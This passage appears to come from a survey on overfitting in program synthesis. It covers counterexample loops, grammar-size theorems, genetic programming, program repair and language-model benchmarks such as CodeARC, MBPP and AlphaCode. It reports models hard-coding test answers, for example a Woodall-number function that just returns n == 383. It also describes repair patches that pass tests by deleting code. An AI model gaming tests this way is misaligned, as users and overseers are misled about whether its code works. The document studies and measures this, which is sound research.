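Suppose the specification is to return the larger of two numbers, x and y, and the learner tries short programs first. It proposes x, and the checker returns the counterexample x = 0, y = 1, for which the output should be 1. The learner then proposes y and receives x = 1, y = 0. If the language includes addition, x + y fits both examples, and a third counterexample, x = 1, y = 1, is needed to rule it out. Without addition, the learner next proposes "if x > y then x, else y", which is correct.

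Overfitting slows this loop because each spurious rule adds a round, even though the checker rejects them all before they reach the user. Researchers can therefore look for overfitting by counting rounds.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* reports experiments with five of these tools: CVC4 and Eusolver, which appeared in the previous section, and SketchAC, Stoch and LoopInvGen. In each of 180 tasks, the tool had to find a loop invariant, which is a statement about a program's variables that stays true on every pass through a loop and is strong enough to prove the program correct. The researchers ran each tool with six grammars in turn. A grammar lists the operations that a synthesiser may use, and each one after the first contained everything in the one before it. The last two columns below give LoopInvGen's results on one task, fib_19.

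| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds on fib_19 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | tests of whether two values are equal | not solved | – |
| Intervals | greater than, less than | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Octagons | addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Peano | arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

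Larger grammars let the tools solve some new tasks, but also made every tool fail, within the 30-minute limit, on tasks it had solved with a smaller grammar. When the grammar allowed multiplication by a constant, CVC4 failed on 21 such tasks, 18 of which it could solve with the Intervals grammar. When the grammar allowed multiplication of variables, LoopInvGen failed on 10 such tasks.

A larger grammar could slow synthesis for two reasons. It contains more programs, so the search takes longer even if the learner never proposes a wrong one. It also contains more programs that fit the examples but are wrong. To separate the two effects, the researchers recorded LoopInvGen's rounds and compared pairs of successful runs on the same task with different grammars. The larger grammar was slower in 65 per cent of pairs. Of these slower pairs, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67 per cent, rose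 in 27 per cent and fell in 6 per cent.

The size of the search therefore explains most of the slowdowns, and overfitting probably contributed to about a quarter of them, or roughly 18 per cent of all the pairs. The true share could be higher, because the comparison leaves out failed runs, and nobody knows how many rounds those would have needed. The figures also come from only one of the five tools.

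The loop in fib_19 counts x up from 0 to n. A second variable, y, starts at m and rises once x passes m, and the tool must prove that y equals n at the end. LoopInvGen found the same invariant with the Peano grammar as with Polyhedra, but it took 88 rounds instead of 57. The invariant contains only comparisons between variables, so it did not need arithmetic. The extra rounds can be traced to expressions the Peano run produced along the way, which tested whether y was 0 or 1 and whether x²y was greater than 1.

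### A theorem about large grammars

*Overfitting in Synthesis* also contains a no-free-lunch theorem for this kind of loop. The theorem in the previous section averaged over all possible targets, whereas this one concerns the number of counterexamples a learner needs. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs and |Y| the number of possible outputs, both finite, and let m be smaller than |X|. Suppose a grammar can express more than

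Σ (from i = 0 to m) of |X|! × |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!

different functions. Then for every learner there is a task that the grammar can solve but the learner cannot solve with m counterexamples, whichever ones the checker chooses. A different learner can solve that same task within m.

The sum counts the possible sequences of at most m counterexamples. There are |X|!/(|X| − i)! ways to pick i different inputs in order, and |Y|^i ways to assign outputs to them. A deterministic learner proposes one program after each sequence, so the sum also limits how many different programs it can propose. If the grammar expresses more functions than that, there is at least one function the learner never proposes, and it fails on a task that requires that function, even though another learner could propose it first.

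Three yes-or-no inputs can occur in 8 combinations, so there are 256 possible functions with a yes-or-no output. There are only 1 + 16 + 224 = 241 possible sequences of at most two counterexamples (m = 2). If a grammar can express all 256 functions, then for every learner there is some task that it can't solve with two counterexamples.

Two further theorems concern overfitting, measured as the number of programs in a grammar that fit a given set of examples but violate the specification. This number never falls when the grammar grows, because the larger grammar contains every wrong program in the smaller one. Once the grammar is large enough, some target exists for which any choice of m examples leaves at least one wrong program that fits them. With the three yes-or-no inputs and two examples, this happens once the grammar expresses more than 112 functions.

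Experiments are still needed to measure how often a real search encounters the extra wrong programs, because the theorems do not establish this. The version for infinitely many inputs also has little practical relevance, because it requires a grammar that expresses uncountably many functions. A grammar whose programs are finite strings over a finite alphabet can express only countably many.

### Searching several grammars together

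If small grammars contain fewer wrong programs, a tool can try them alongside the large one. For a task set in the fourth grammar, the researchers ran four copies of each tool at once, one for each of the first four grammars, and accepted the first solution. Any solution from a smaller grammar is valid because the larger grammar includes it. A single copy of a tool failed less often at first and then more often as the grammar grew. With several copies, each tool failed less often at a given grammar size, and failures tended to keep falling as the grammar grew.

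Six copies use a lot of computing power, so the researchers also built a version of LoopInvGen that mixes the grammars in one search. It estimates how many programs of a given size a grammar contains by raising the grammar's number of symbols to the power of that size. It then works through the combinations of grammar and size from the smallest estimate to the largest, so a longer program made from a few basic symbols can come before a shorter one from a rich grammar. This is close to ordering programs by their length in bits, as in the Occam bound. This version solved 117 tasks from a 2018 synthesis competition in 429 seconds, compared with 115 in 2,191 seconds for the version tuned for the competition. Part of the gain must come from having fewer programs to try, not from less overfitting.

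The definition of overfitting in *Overfitting in Synthesis* does not cover tools like FlashFill, because their examples are the entire specification and every program that fits the examples therefore meets it. The remedy of searching larger and larger grammars in turn still seems to work for these tools. The paper cites a spreadsheet tool that used this method and needed significantly fewer examples to find programs that worked on new data.

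### Genetic programming

Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs and runs them on training cases, which are its visible examples. It selects parents from the programs that do well, changes them at random to make the next generation, and repeats until a program passes all the cases or the run reaches its limit.

Researchers in this field usually test their systems on two benchmark suites, PSB1 (29 tasks) and PSB2 (25 tasks). In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) ran the PushGP system 100 times on each PSB2 task. Each run could try about 1.2 million programs, with 1,000 per generation and up to 1,200 generations. They supplied either 200 or 50 training cases, including some chosen to cover unusual inputs, and then tested the resulting program on 2,000 other cases. They also gave the tasks to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as examples,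 a description or both.

| Synthesiser | Tasks solved with 200 cases | Tasks solved with 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, examples only | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, description and examples | 18 | 18 |

A task counts as solved if at least one of the 100 attempts passed every training case and every test. This makes the table a poor measure of overfitting, because a PushGP run could fail either by never finding a program that fitted the training cases or by finding one that then gave wrong outputs on new inputs. Only the second is overfitting, and the published success rates don't separate the two. GPT-4o's failures are also mixed, because it wrote one program per attempt without first checking it against the examples.

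Overfitting could explain why PushGP solved fewer tasks with 50 cases, since fewer cases rule out fewer wrong programs. But the cause could also be that fewer cases give the search less information about which parents to choose. Over all 25 tasks, the change was modest, from about 18 per cent of runs succeeding with 200 cases to about 15 per cent with 50. On one task, which asks for the squares of a number's digits, PushGP had 15 successful runs with 50 cases and none with 200. Several of the 17 tasks in the table count as solved because of a single successful run out of 100.

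GPT-4o solved the same 18 tasks with 50 examples as with 200 when it also had a description. Without a description, both systems solved fewer tasks with 50 examples than with 200, although GPT-4o solved only one fewer.

Evolved programs often contain instructions that don't affect the results on the training cases. Random changes introduce these instructions, and selection on the training cases does not penalise them. Researchers can remove many of them by simplifying the program after it has passed. A simplifier repeatedly deletes a few instructions at random, reruns the training cases, and keeps the shorter program if it still passes them all.

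The simplified program gives the same outputs on the training cases but may behave differently on other inputs. Suppose an evolved program squares its input, except that it returns 7 for anything above 50, and no training case is above 50. Deleting the exception makes the program correct if the user wanted every input squared. But if the user wanted different treatment above 50, and the evolved program happened to provide it, the simplifier would delete that too. Simplification applies the preference for short programs after the search has ended, and it doesn't remove a spurious rule when every part of it is needed to match the training outputs.

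### Program repair

Automated program repair starts from a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. Search-based repair tools edit the program until it passes every test. Lyu and colleagues describe two such tools. GenProg uses genetic programming, and RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit in a random search. This is a very direct form of selection on tests, because passing the tests is the only reason the developer receives an edit.

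The edited program can pass by doing less than before. The following function should delete files that are older than a limit in days:

```
def clean(files, limit):
    for f in files:
        if f.age > limit - 1:
            f.delete()
```

With a limit of 30, the function wrongly deletes files that are exactly 30 days old. Suppose the failing test checks that a 30-day-old file survives. Changing `limit - 1` to `limit` fixes the fault. Replacing `f.delete()` with an instruction that does nothing also makes the test pass, because the function then never deletes anything. Both patches pass unless another test checks that old files are deleted.

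The developer could add a test that requires a 100-day-old file to be deleted. This rules out the patch that deletes nothing, but a patch that changes the condition to `f.age > limit + 50` passes both tests and leaves 60-day-old files in place.

A preference for short programs discourages repairs that add an if-statement for every test, but it does not protect against patches that remove code. Removing a line shortens the program and is one of the smallest possible edits, so a search that tries small edits first may find such a patch before the correct one.

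Lyu and colleagues regard overfitting to the tests as a more serious problem for search-based repair than the size of the search. They say that constraint-based tools reduce overfitting. These tools analyse the program symbolically to find the constraints a replacement expression must meet for the tests to pass, then build an expression that meets them. The constraints can still be too weak. In the file example, the original test only requires the condition to be false for a 30-day-old file, so a condition that is always false passes.

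Other repair tools use remedies similar to FlashFill's. Prophet ranks candidate patches with a machine learning model. CrashRepair, which repairs security faults, also generates tests automatically and prioritizes those that distinguish between candidate patches. These tests serve the same purpose as highlighting the cells on which matching programs disagree, but someone or something must still determine which behaviour is correct.

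Overfitting in all these tools requires only a search and an incomplete specification. The search can follow a person's list of preferences, go through programs in order of size or make random edits, and none of the tools uses a reward to change a model. But these experiments can't show which matching programs a language model tends to write. Gulwani's ranking is written down and an enumerating tool has a fixed order, so anyone can work out in advance which of two matching programs the tool will return. A language model's tendencies come from its training text and aren't written down anywhere, so researchers have to give the model examples and look at the programs it writes.

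## Experiments with language models given examples and no description

Most requests for code include a description, which usually gives a model more information about the intended function than a few examples could. Researchers therefore leave the description out when they want to find out what a model infers from the examples alone.

As in the genetic programming experiments, many published success rates do not separate programs that contradict a visible example from overfitted programs, which match every visible example but fail on other inputs. A low success rate alone is therefore not evidence of overfitting.

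### Lists, text and drawings

In 2024, Li and Ellis tested models on three kinds of task. For the list tasks, the model saw ten lists of numbers with their outputs, and 54 more were held out for testing. The text tasks were spreadsheet edits like those FlashFill handles, with up to ten visible examples and at least one held out. For the drawing tasks, the model received a picture as a grid of digits and had to write a program to draw it with a simulated pen.

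Existing models did poorly, so Li and Ellis fine-tuned an open code model, DeepSeekCoder. They started with 40 to 200 problems of each kind and had a language model write thousands of similar programs and inputs for them. They ran these programs to get the outputs, then trained DeepSeekCoder to reproduce each program from its examples, with no reward for passing tests.

The fine-tuned model solved 90 per cent of the drawing tasks and 82 per cent of the text tasks, while FlashFill solved 33 per cent of the text tasks. The model also did better than GPT-4 and the best earlier search tools on lists. However, it almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt, so these scores depend on using tests to choose among its attempts.

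On the text tasks, the model wrote at least one correct program for 88 per cent of problems, but the system chose at random among the programs that matched the examples and returned a correct one for only 82 per cent. For the 6 per cent in between, it returned an overfitted program although it also had a correct one. The remaining 12 per cent includes problems for which no program matched and problems for which every matching program was wrong. The system therefore returned an overfitted program for between 6 and 18 per cent of problems, plus any for which a wrong program passed the held-out tests by luck. The drawing tasks can't reveal this overfitting because they have no other inputs on which a program could fail.

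Fine-tuning helped less on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version of the model solved 76 per cent of text tasks after training on similar ones, but 59 per cent after training on an easier collection of tasks. Given a hand-drawn picture as the visible example, a model trained on clean computer graphics mostly wrote programs that did not fit it.

Published scores for later models come from other tasks. Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, asked for programs that rearrange tables. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79.7 per cent, compared with 57.1 and 47.3 per cent for two search tools. These scores are the average share of correct cells, not the share of tasks solved. Zhang and Park also ran each program on the visible example and sent any mismatch back to GPT-4o for correction, but on its own this did not help, and the score was 78.6 per cent. Such a loop can only repair programs that fail the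 visible example, and they found that many of the wrong programs came from ambiguous tasks.

Scores are lower on ARC, a set of puzzles in which each example shows one coloured grid changed into another. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) reports that with one attempt per puzzle, GPT-4.1 solved 8 per cent, Claude 4 Sonnet 21 per cent and o3-mini 33 per cent. These figures don't separate the two kinds of failure either. The study's best system generated 30,000 candidates per puzzle, chose an answer by majority vote and solved 52 per cent. It would have solved 57 per cent if it had always chosen the best candidate, and this gap of five points is similar to the one Li and Ellis found.

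### CodeARC

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeARC*, built a larger benchmark from 1,114 Python functions, which they took from three public collections of programming exercises. The model has to reconstruct each function without seeing its code:

1. The model sees ten input-output pairs.
2. It can run the hidden function on inputs of its choice until it has seen 30 pairs in total.
3. It submits a program, and testing software looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ.
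4. If the software finds one, the model receives it as a counterexample and may submit one more program.

This resembles the counterexample loop in the previous section, except that the checker compares two programs by running them and can't prove that they always agree.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 18 models, reconstructing 52.7 per cent of the functions. GPT-4o reconstructed 28.7 per cent, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, reconstructed 4.8 per cent. A second version of the benchmark also gave the model the function's original name, such as `is_palindrome`. A name is a very short description, and including it raised these scores to 59.5, 37.8 and 11.0 per cent.

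Wei and colleagues also checked the first program that o3-mini submitted for each task, counting the versions with and without names as separate tasks:

| o3-mini's first program | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one of the ten visible examples | 722 | 32.4% |
| Passes all ten but differs from the hidden function elsewhere | 640 | 28.7% |
| Passes all ten, and the software finds no difference | 866 | 38.9% |

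Of the 1,506 programs that matched all ten examples, 42 per cent were wrong. These overfitted programs made up nearly half of all failures. Raising the limit on visible input-output pairs from 10 to 30 increased o3-mini's final success rate slightly, from 51.3 to 56.1 per cent.

OpenAI trains its reasoning models, including o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, so the 42 per cent is not a rate for models without reward optimisation. o3-mini also dates from early 2025. Newer CodeARC results from Chan and Cotterell cover six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but no frontier model.

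### Hard-coded programs

A program that matches the examples and fails elsewhere may be a lookup table or a spurious rule, and the success rates above don't show which. Shi, Dai and colleagues (2023) looked at the code in *LambdaBeam*. They gave 200 list tasks to PaLM 62B, a Google language model with additional training on Python code. Half of the tasks were handwritten, half came from randomly generated programs, and each had two to five visible examples. The model wrote batches of 16 programs until one matched all the examples or ten minutes had passed. Shi and colleagues then ran any matching program on two held-out tests.

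On the random tasks, many of the programs that matched the examples were wrong, and many of the wrong ones were chains of if-statements that stored the examples. The search tools in the same experiment produced fewer of these false positives. They favoured small programs, and their domain-specific language could not express such chains.

Shi and colleagues do not describe any training on rewards, so their result is evidence that a model can hard-code examples without such training. But their procedure also selected programs using tests, which makes overfitting look more common than in the model's raw output. On a hard task, the first program to match the examples may be a lookup table even if the model rarely writes one, because it writes correct programs even less often.

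None of the other studies in this section counts hard-coded programs separately. Someone would have to read the 640 overfitted CodeARC programs to learn how many were lookup tables.

### A language model as a prior over programs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a program's successive tokens gives the probability that the model writes that program, which can serve as the program's weight in a prior. Different programs can compute the same function, so a function's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it. Unlike a prior based on length, which favours short programs, this prior favours code that resembles the model's training data, so it can give more weight to a long but common routine than to a short, unusual one.

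*HYSYNTH* (2024) uses this prior to guide a search tool. It has a language model write some programs for a task, estimates from them which operations the solution probably needs, and searches the most likely combinations first. The guided search solved more tasks than an unguided one. The model alone solved at most five tasks in each of three domains. In two of them, it had to write in an unfamiliar domain-specific language, and 14 to 22 per cent of its programs were invalid.

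Examples can also change which programs the model is likely to write. Li and Ellis compared several predictors of how many attempts their fine-tuned model would need. The best was the probability the model gave the program after it was shown the examples. Program length and the program's probability without the examples were both poor predictors. The model was therefore not just writing common programs and relying on the filter to find one that matched.

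Chan and Cotterell use the prior to decide what to ask the user. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The language model writes 64 programs from the visible examples, and the algorithm discards any that contradict them.
2. The algorithm runs the remaining programs on 64 plausible inputs, which a language model generated beforehand, and groups the programs that give the same output for all of them.
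3. If one group has more than half of the total weight, the algorithm returns a program from that group.
4. Otherwise, it picks the input whose correct output it expects to be most informative, asks for that output, and removes every group that predicted a different one.
5. If too few programs remain, the language model writes new ones from all the examples so far. The algorithm corrects their weights to match the original prior and returns to step 3.

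### One round of questions

Suppose a user gives a single example, with input [4, 7, 2] and output 7. Of 64 sampled programs, 60 match it and fall into four groups. The last three columns show each group's predicted outputs for three possible questions.

| Group | Weight | [1, 9, 3] | [5, 2, 8, 6, 4] | [6, 3, 4, 1, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 45% | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Second item | 30% | 9 | 2 | 3 |
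| First odd number | 15% | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle item | 10% | 9 | 8 | 4 |

No group has more than half of the weight, so the algorithm asks the user a question. It scores each input by −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the total weight on each possible answer. For [1, 9, 3], the answer 9 has 85 per cent of the weight and 1 has 15 per cent, so the input scores 0.61 bits. The user would probably say 9, which would rule out only the second-smallest group. The second list splits the weight into 55, 30 and 15 per cent and scores 1.41 bits. The third scores 1.37 bits, so the algorithm asks about the second.

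If the user answers 8, "second item" and "first odd number" drop out. The other two groups now have 82 and 18 per cent of the weight, and the algorithm stops and returns a program for the largest number. But a user who wanted the middle item would also have answered 8. Asking about the third list would have revealed the mistake, because the two groups give different outputs for it.

### Better scores and overconfident guesses

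Chan and Cotterell compared their algorithm with the original CodeARC agent, in which the model chooses the queries and when to submit. Both used the version without function names. The agent could have two submissions checked, while the algorithm submitted only once. The table shows the results when each started with one example. The last two columns divide the algorithm's failures into the two kinds.

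| Model | Agent correct | Algorithm correct | Algorithm returned a wrong program | Algorithm found no matching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 52% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6% | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Ministral 8B | 24% | 17% | 42% | 40% |

The algorithm did better with every model except Ministral 8B. The largest gain was with Olmo 3 7B, whose score rose from 11 to 33 per cent when both methods started with ten examples. The highest score was 41.5 per cent, from Qwen2.5 32B with ten examples.

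Depending on the model, between 52 and 72 per cent of the programs that the algorithm returned in the one-example runs were wrong. Those runs used fewer than three examples on average, so a wrong program could easily match them all. Olmo 3 7B found a matching program more often than any other model and also returned the largest number of wrong programs. A model that is good at matching examples can still overfit, and it can return a wrong program where another model would have found no match.

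Part of the improvement over the agent came from writing more programs. As a control, Chan and Cotterell had each model write 112 programs, about as many as the algorithm used, and returned one from the largest matching group without asking any questions. With Olmo 3 7B, accuracy was 6 per cent for the agent, 16 per cent for the control and 24 per cent for the full algorithm. The choice of question mattered less. Asking about random inputs took roughly one more example per run and gave similar accuracy, because accuracy depended mainly on whether the model had written a correct program at all.

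The main weakness was that each model's prior put too much weight on its largest group of programs. If a prior is well calibrated, a group with 70 per cent of the weight should be correct about 70 per cent of the time. For all six models, the largest group before any questions were asked was correct far less often than its weight implied. Returning a program from that group without asking questions was correct on only 14 to 22 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. An overconfident prior makes the algorithm stop too early, as in the worked example.

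Chan and Cotterell varied the number of inputs used to test the programs from 2 to 256. Larger sets separated more programs that had looked identical. The algorithm then settled on the correct group less often, but when it did, the program it returned was more likely to be right. The prior also depends on the prompt. Some of their prompts asked the model to avoid the most obvious implementation, and varying the prompt and the randomness of sampling changed accuracy by 7 to 18 points.

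### Choosing with data the model has not seen

When no user is available to answer questions, held-out examples can help choose between programs. Singhal and colleagues study functions that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or a string is a palindrome. Their method, LLM-PV, starts with 200 random inputs and their correct answers. It keeps some of these examples for validation and shows the rest to a language model, which proposes programs. It runs every program on the validation examples and returns the one with the fewest errors, without ever giving the validation results to the model.

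This largely removes the advantage of a lookup table. A table that stores the visible answers and guesses the rest should get about half the validation examples wrong if the two answers are equally common. Choosing between programs weakens the validation evidence only slightly. If one of 50 proposed programs passes 100 validation examples, the Occam bound with equal weights limits its error to 6.9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a single program chosen in advance.

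In one run on prime numbers, the model first proposed rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then rules based on remainders after division, which matched most of the visible examples. It finally proposed the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for testing primes, which matched all the labels. LLM-PV often found the exact rule from the 200 examples, and its programs often worked on inputs much longer than those in the examples. Neural networks that Singhal and colleagues trained directly on the same data commonly fitted it but failed on longer inputs. However, Miller–Rabin is a textbook algorithm, so the model could reproduce it from its training data once primality was a candidate rule. The prime-number run is therefore weaker evidence of how LLM-PV would perform on unpublished functions.

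Spreadsheet users rarely have 200 labelled examples, but they do have the other rows in the sheet. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses these unlabelled inputs to choose among programs that fit the labelled examples. One of its tasks turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". Suppose one program that fits this example copies a single word after the comma, and another copies everything from the comma to the bracket. On "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", the first returns "State: New" and the second returns "State: New Jersey". A language model that has learned the names of US states can pick the second output without help from the user.

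SYNTRA samples many programs, keeps those that match the visible examples, and runs them on all the other inputs. It merges programs whose outputs are identical, then picks the input whose answer would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case. A language model chooses among the candidates' outputs for that input, and SYNTRA removes every program that disagrees with the choice. It then picks another input in the same way, repeating until one set of outputs remains.

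In tests on text edits, Python exercises, one-dimensional grid puzzles and simulated environments, SYNTRA increased accuracy by as much as 196 per cent, nearly tripling it. The Python exercises also came with descriptions, so they don't test examples alone. SYNTRA can return a correct set of outputs only if at least one sampled program produces it. The language model can also eliminate a correct program by choosing the wrong output, because it has to predict the intended output, which the user in Chan and Cotterell's setting already knows.

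### Published functions and unusual targets

These experiments measure inference from examples imperfectly because many of the functions are public. All of the CodeARC functions come from published exercises. Removing the descriptions and names makes them harder to recognise, but a model that sees "Fizz" and "Buzz" among the outputs can still recall the usual solution. Such an answer counts as a success even if the model inferred very little. Similarly, Li and Ellis's model solved all ten of a set of well-known list tasks, but they acknowledge that many of these were probably in its training data.

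Unusual functions create the opposite problem, because a model can make a sensible guess from three examples and still be wrong. In the random tasks that Shi and colleagues used, the correct answer is the smallest program in a particular domain-specific language, whether or not a person would ever want it, and the examples are random and often uninformative. Shi and colleagues found that the language model's success depended more on how natural a task was than on the size of its solution.

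Ordinary functions can have details that are hard to guess from examples. In one CodeARC task, the hidden function checks whether all the items in a list are different. The model's first program compared every pair of items and passed the visible examples. The testing software then tried a list containing items that Python cannot put in a set. The hidden function used a set, so it crashed, while the model's program returned an answer. CodeARC counted the program as wrong, and the model switched to a set, which would make its program crash too, although many users would have preferred the first version.

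The 42 per cent of matching programs that CodeARC rejected may therefore include some that a user would accept. Chan and Cotterell raise the same concern about their calibration result, since the model's top-ranked program might match functions people would consider plausible more often than it matches the benchmark's functions.

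## Audits of generated code using additional tests

A model given a description of the task depends less on the examples, but it can still write a program that passes every visible test and gives wrong results on other inputs. Auditors look for such programs by testing passing code on new inputs and sometimes by reading it.

### What an added test can reveal

A typical audit goes as follows:

1. The auditor collects programs that passed the original tests.
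2. A person, a language model or a tool that alters existing inputs produces new inputs.
3. A trusted source supplies the correct output for each one.
4. The auditor runs the programs and, where an output differs, checks whether the program or the test is at fault.

The trusted source of correct outputs may be a person or a reference solution. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a study of the tests behind programming contests, uses a stricter procedure. It requires several independent solutions accepted by the contest site to produce the same output, and it uses slow but simple solutions to resolve any differences. A separate check, written from the problem statement alone, rejects any input the statement doesn't allow.

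The task description must also determine the correct output. One task in *Terminal-Bench-LILT* asks for a script that follows the Czech rules on where a line of text may break. The instruction gives only some of the rules, and the held-out sentences test others. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* considers this fair because the rules form a closed set that a programmer can look up. Its German VAT task is tested only on a fixed list of products because the list of VAT exceptions is open-ended.

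Published audits often run together three counts that need different evidence:

| What the auditor counts | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Programs that fail added tests | Run the programs |
| Programs with a spurious rule | Run them where the suspected rule and the intended function differ, and see whether other examples lead to other code |
| Hard-coded programs | Read the code |

Many programs can fail added tests even if none of them is hard-coded.

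### A 2021 model trained without rewards

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested Google language models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters. The models were trained to predict text from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Some of the web pages contained code, but the researchers did not specifically include source files. Training did not reward programs for passing tests, so the paper is the best early record of how a base model behaves when it is shown the tests.

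The researchers also created MBPP, the collection of Python exercises that Zhang later used. Each of its 974 exercises has a short description and three assertions, which are lines of code that state the correct output for a given input. For each of 500 exercises, the researchers gave the largest model a few solved exercises, followed by the new exercise's description and assertions, and had it write 80 programs. An exercise counted as solved if at least one program passed all three assertions.

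| Assertions in the prompt | Exercises solved | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

Programs had to pass all three assertions, however many the prompt included. When the prompt included one, the other two served as held-out tests. A program that stored only the visible answer would usually have failed them, so widespread hard-coding should have made the score much lower with one assertion than with three. It was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 16 exercises. (The paper's text gives three exercises, which does not match its table.) The larger gain from the first assertion may have come from seeing the format of the inputs and outputs, because the prompts without assertions gave only the function's name.

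One exercise asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Its assertions include removing "l" from "hello", which should give "heo", and "P" from "PHP", which should give "H". In these assertions, the character never appears more than twice in a string. Every program the model wrote for this exercise removed all occurrences and passed. An added test with "l" and "hellolloll" exposed the error, because the correct output is "helollol".

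To estimate how common such errors were, the researchers wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 exercises. The model's solutions to 33 of these passed the normal tests, but four of the 33, about 12 per cent, failed the harder ones. With so few exercises, the true share could plausibly be from 3 to 28 per cent.

The 12 per cent figure is also a share of exercises, not of programs. If ten of the 80 programs for an exercise passed the assertions and nine of those failed the harder tests, the exercise still counted as solved. The share of wrong programs among those that passed the assertions may therefore have been higher than 12 per cent.

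### The Woodall program

Austin and colleagues report that the model "very occasionally" hard-coded the answers. Their example is an exercise on Woodall numbers, which have the form n × 2ⁿ − 1 and begin 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, 895. The assertions require True for 383 and False for 254 and 200. The model's program started with False and changed the result to True only if the input was 383, so it was equivalent to this:

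```
def is_woodall(n):
    return n == 383
```

Hard-coding takes little code here because the output is only yes or no. The program stores the one input whose answer is True and returns False for everything else, so one comparison satisfies three assertions. It would have passed even if the model had seen only the assertion for 383. By contrast, the three assertions for a sorting exercise contain lists with 20 numbers in total. A lookup table would have to store those numbers in both their original and sorted order, which would take far more code than calling Python's sorting function.

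Random tests are also bad at catching this program. Seven of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are Woodall numbers, so the program is wrong on only six of the 1,000 inputs. A hundred random inputs from that range have about a 45 per cent chance of exposing it. An auditor who knows what a Woodall number is can expose it with one test, such as 7.

The paper doesn't report how many programs were hard-coded, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from its other figures. Because the prompt contained all three assertions, a working lookup table would always have counted as a solution. Yet for 41.6 per cent of exercises, none of the 80 programs passed. If every program had the same chance h of being a working lookup table, the share of exercises without one would be (1 − h)^80, which must be at least 41.6 per cent, so h can be at most about 1.1 per cent. The true rate was probably much lower,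 since most of the solved exercises had programs that also passed the harder tests. But the average could exceed 1.1 per cent if hard-coding were concentrated in certain exercises, such as those with yes-or-no answers.

### Familiar exercises

The model might also have reproduced solutions from its training data. To check, Austin and colleagues searched that data for lines from the exercises' reference solutions, excluding lines that were common within MBPP. For 32 of the 974 exercises (3.3 per cent), a single document contained more than half of the lines. For 91.5 per cent, at most two lines matched. The search would miss copies with renamed variables, and it compared the training data with the reference solutions, not with the programs the model wrote.

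Some of the model's mistakes did look like answers to better-known exercises. Asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the model returned the largest digit, and asked for a "maximum difference", it computed a maximum. Most of the model's programs for these exercises failed. Returning the largest digit contradicts any ordinary example of the task, so the model wrote that program despite the assertions. The character-removal program may also be an answer to a better-known exercise, since deleting every occurrence of a character is a more common task than deleting the first and last. In that case, it passed only because the assertions were too weak to reject it.

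### AlphaCode's false positives

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests. A contest problem has a long description and usually one or two example tests, and the other tests are hidden. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem. More than 99 per cent failed the example tests and were discarded. AlphaCode grouped the rest by their outputs on additional inputs and submitted at most ten.

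Many of the programs that passed the examples still failed the hidden tests. The largest model, with 41 billion parameters, generated at least one program that passed the examples for 92 per cent of the 117 validation problems, but the system solved only 34 per cent with ten submissions per problem. The gap between these figures is an upper limit on overfitting to the examples, because the hidden tests also reject correct programs that run too slowly.

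The published false positive rates are for programs that had passed all the tests in a dataset, including the hidden ones. For each dataset, the researchers picked 50 problems that a smaller version of AlphaCode had solved and inspected one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Average tests per problem | Wrong programs among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% |
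| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% |

The original CodeContests tests were weak partly because the researchers could not collect long tests, which the contest website does not display in full. They made new inputs by changing numbers and characters in existing ones, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints that answer would pass. The fall from 62 to 4 per cent reflects both changes.

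The high false positive rates reflect weak tests combined with selection from a very large number of attempts. Storing the visible examples cannot explain most of the false positives, because the programs also passed tests the model had never seen. AlphaCode is also not a clean example of a model trained without rewards, because its fine-tuning used GOLD, a reinforcement learning method. GOLD learns from a fixed set of existing solutions and does not reward the model's own programs for passing tests.

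### More tests for HumanEval

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python tasks whose descriptions often include an example or two. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs from each reference solution, and a program then altered these to produce up to 1,000 more. For half of the tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions that filter out invalid inputs.

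The table shows scores for one program per task. The last column is the share of previously passing programs that failed the added tests.

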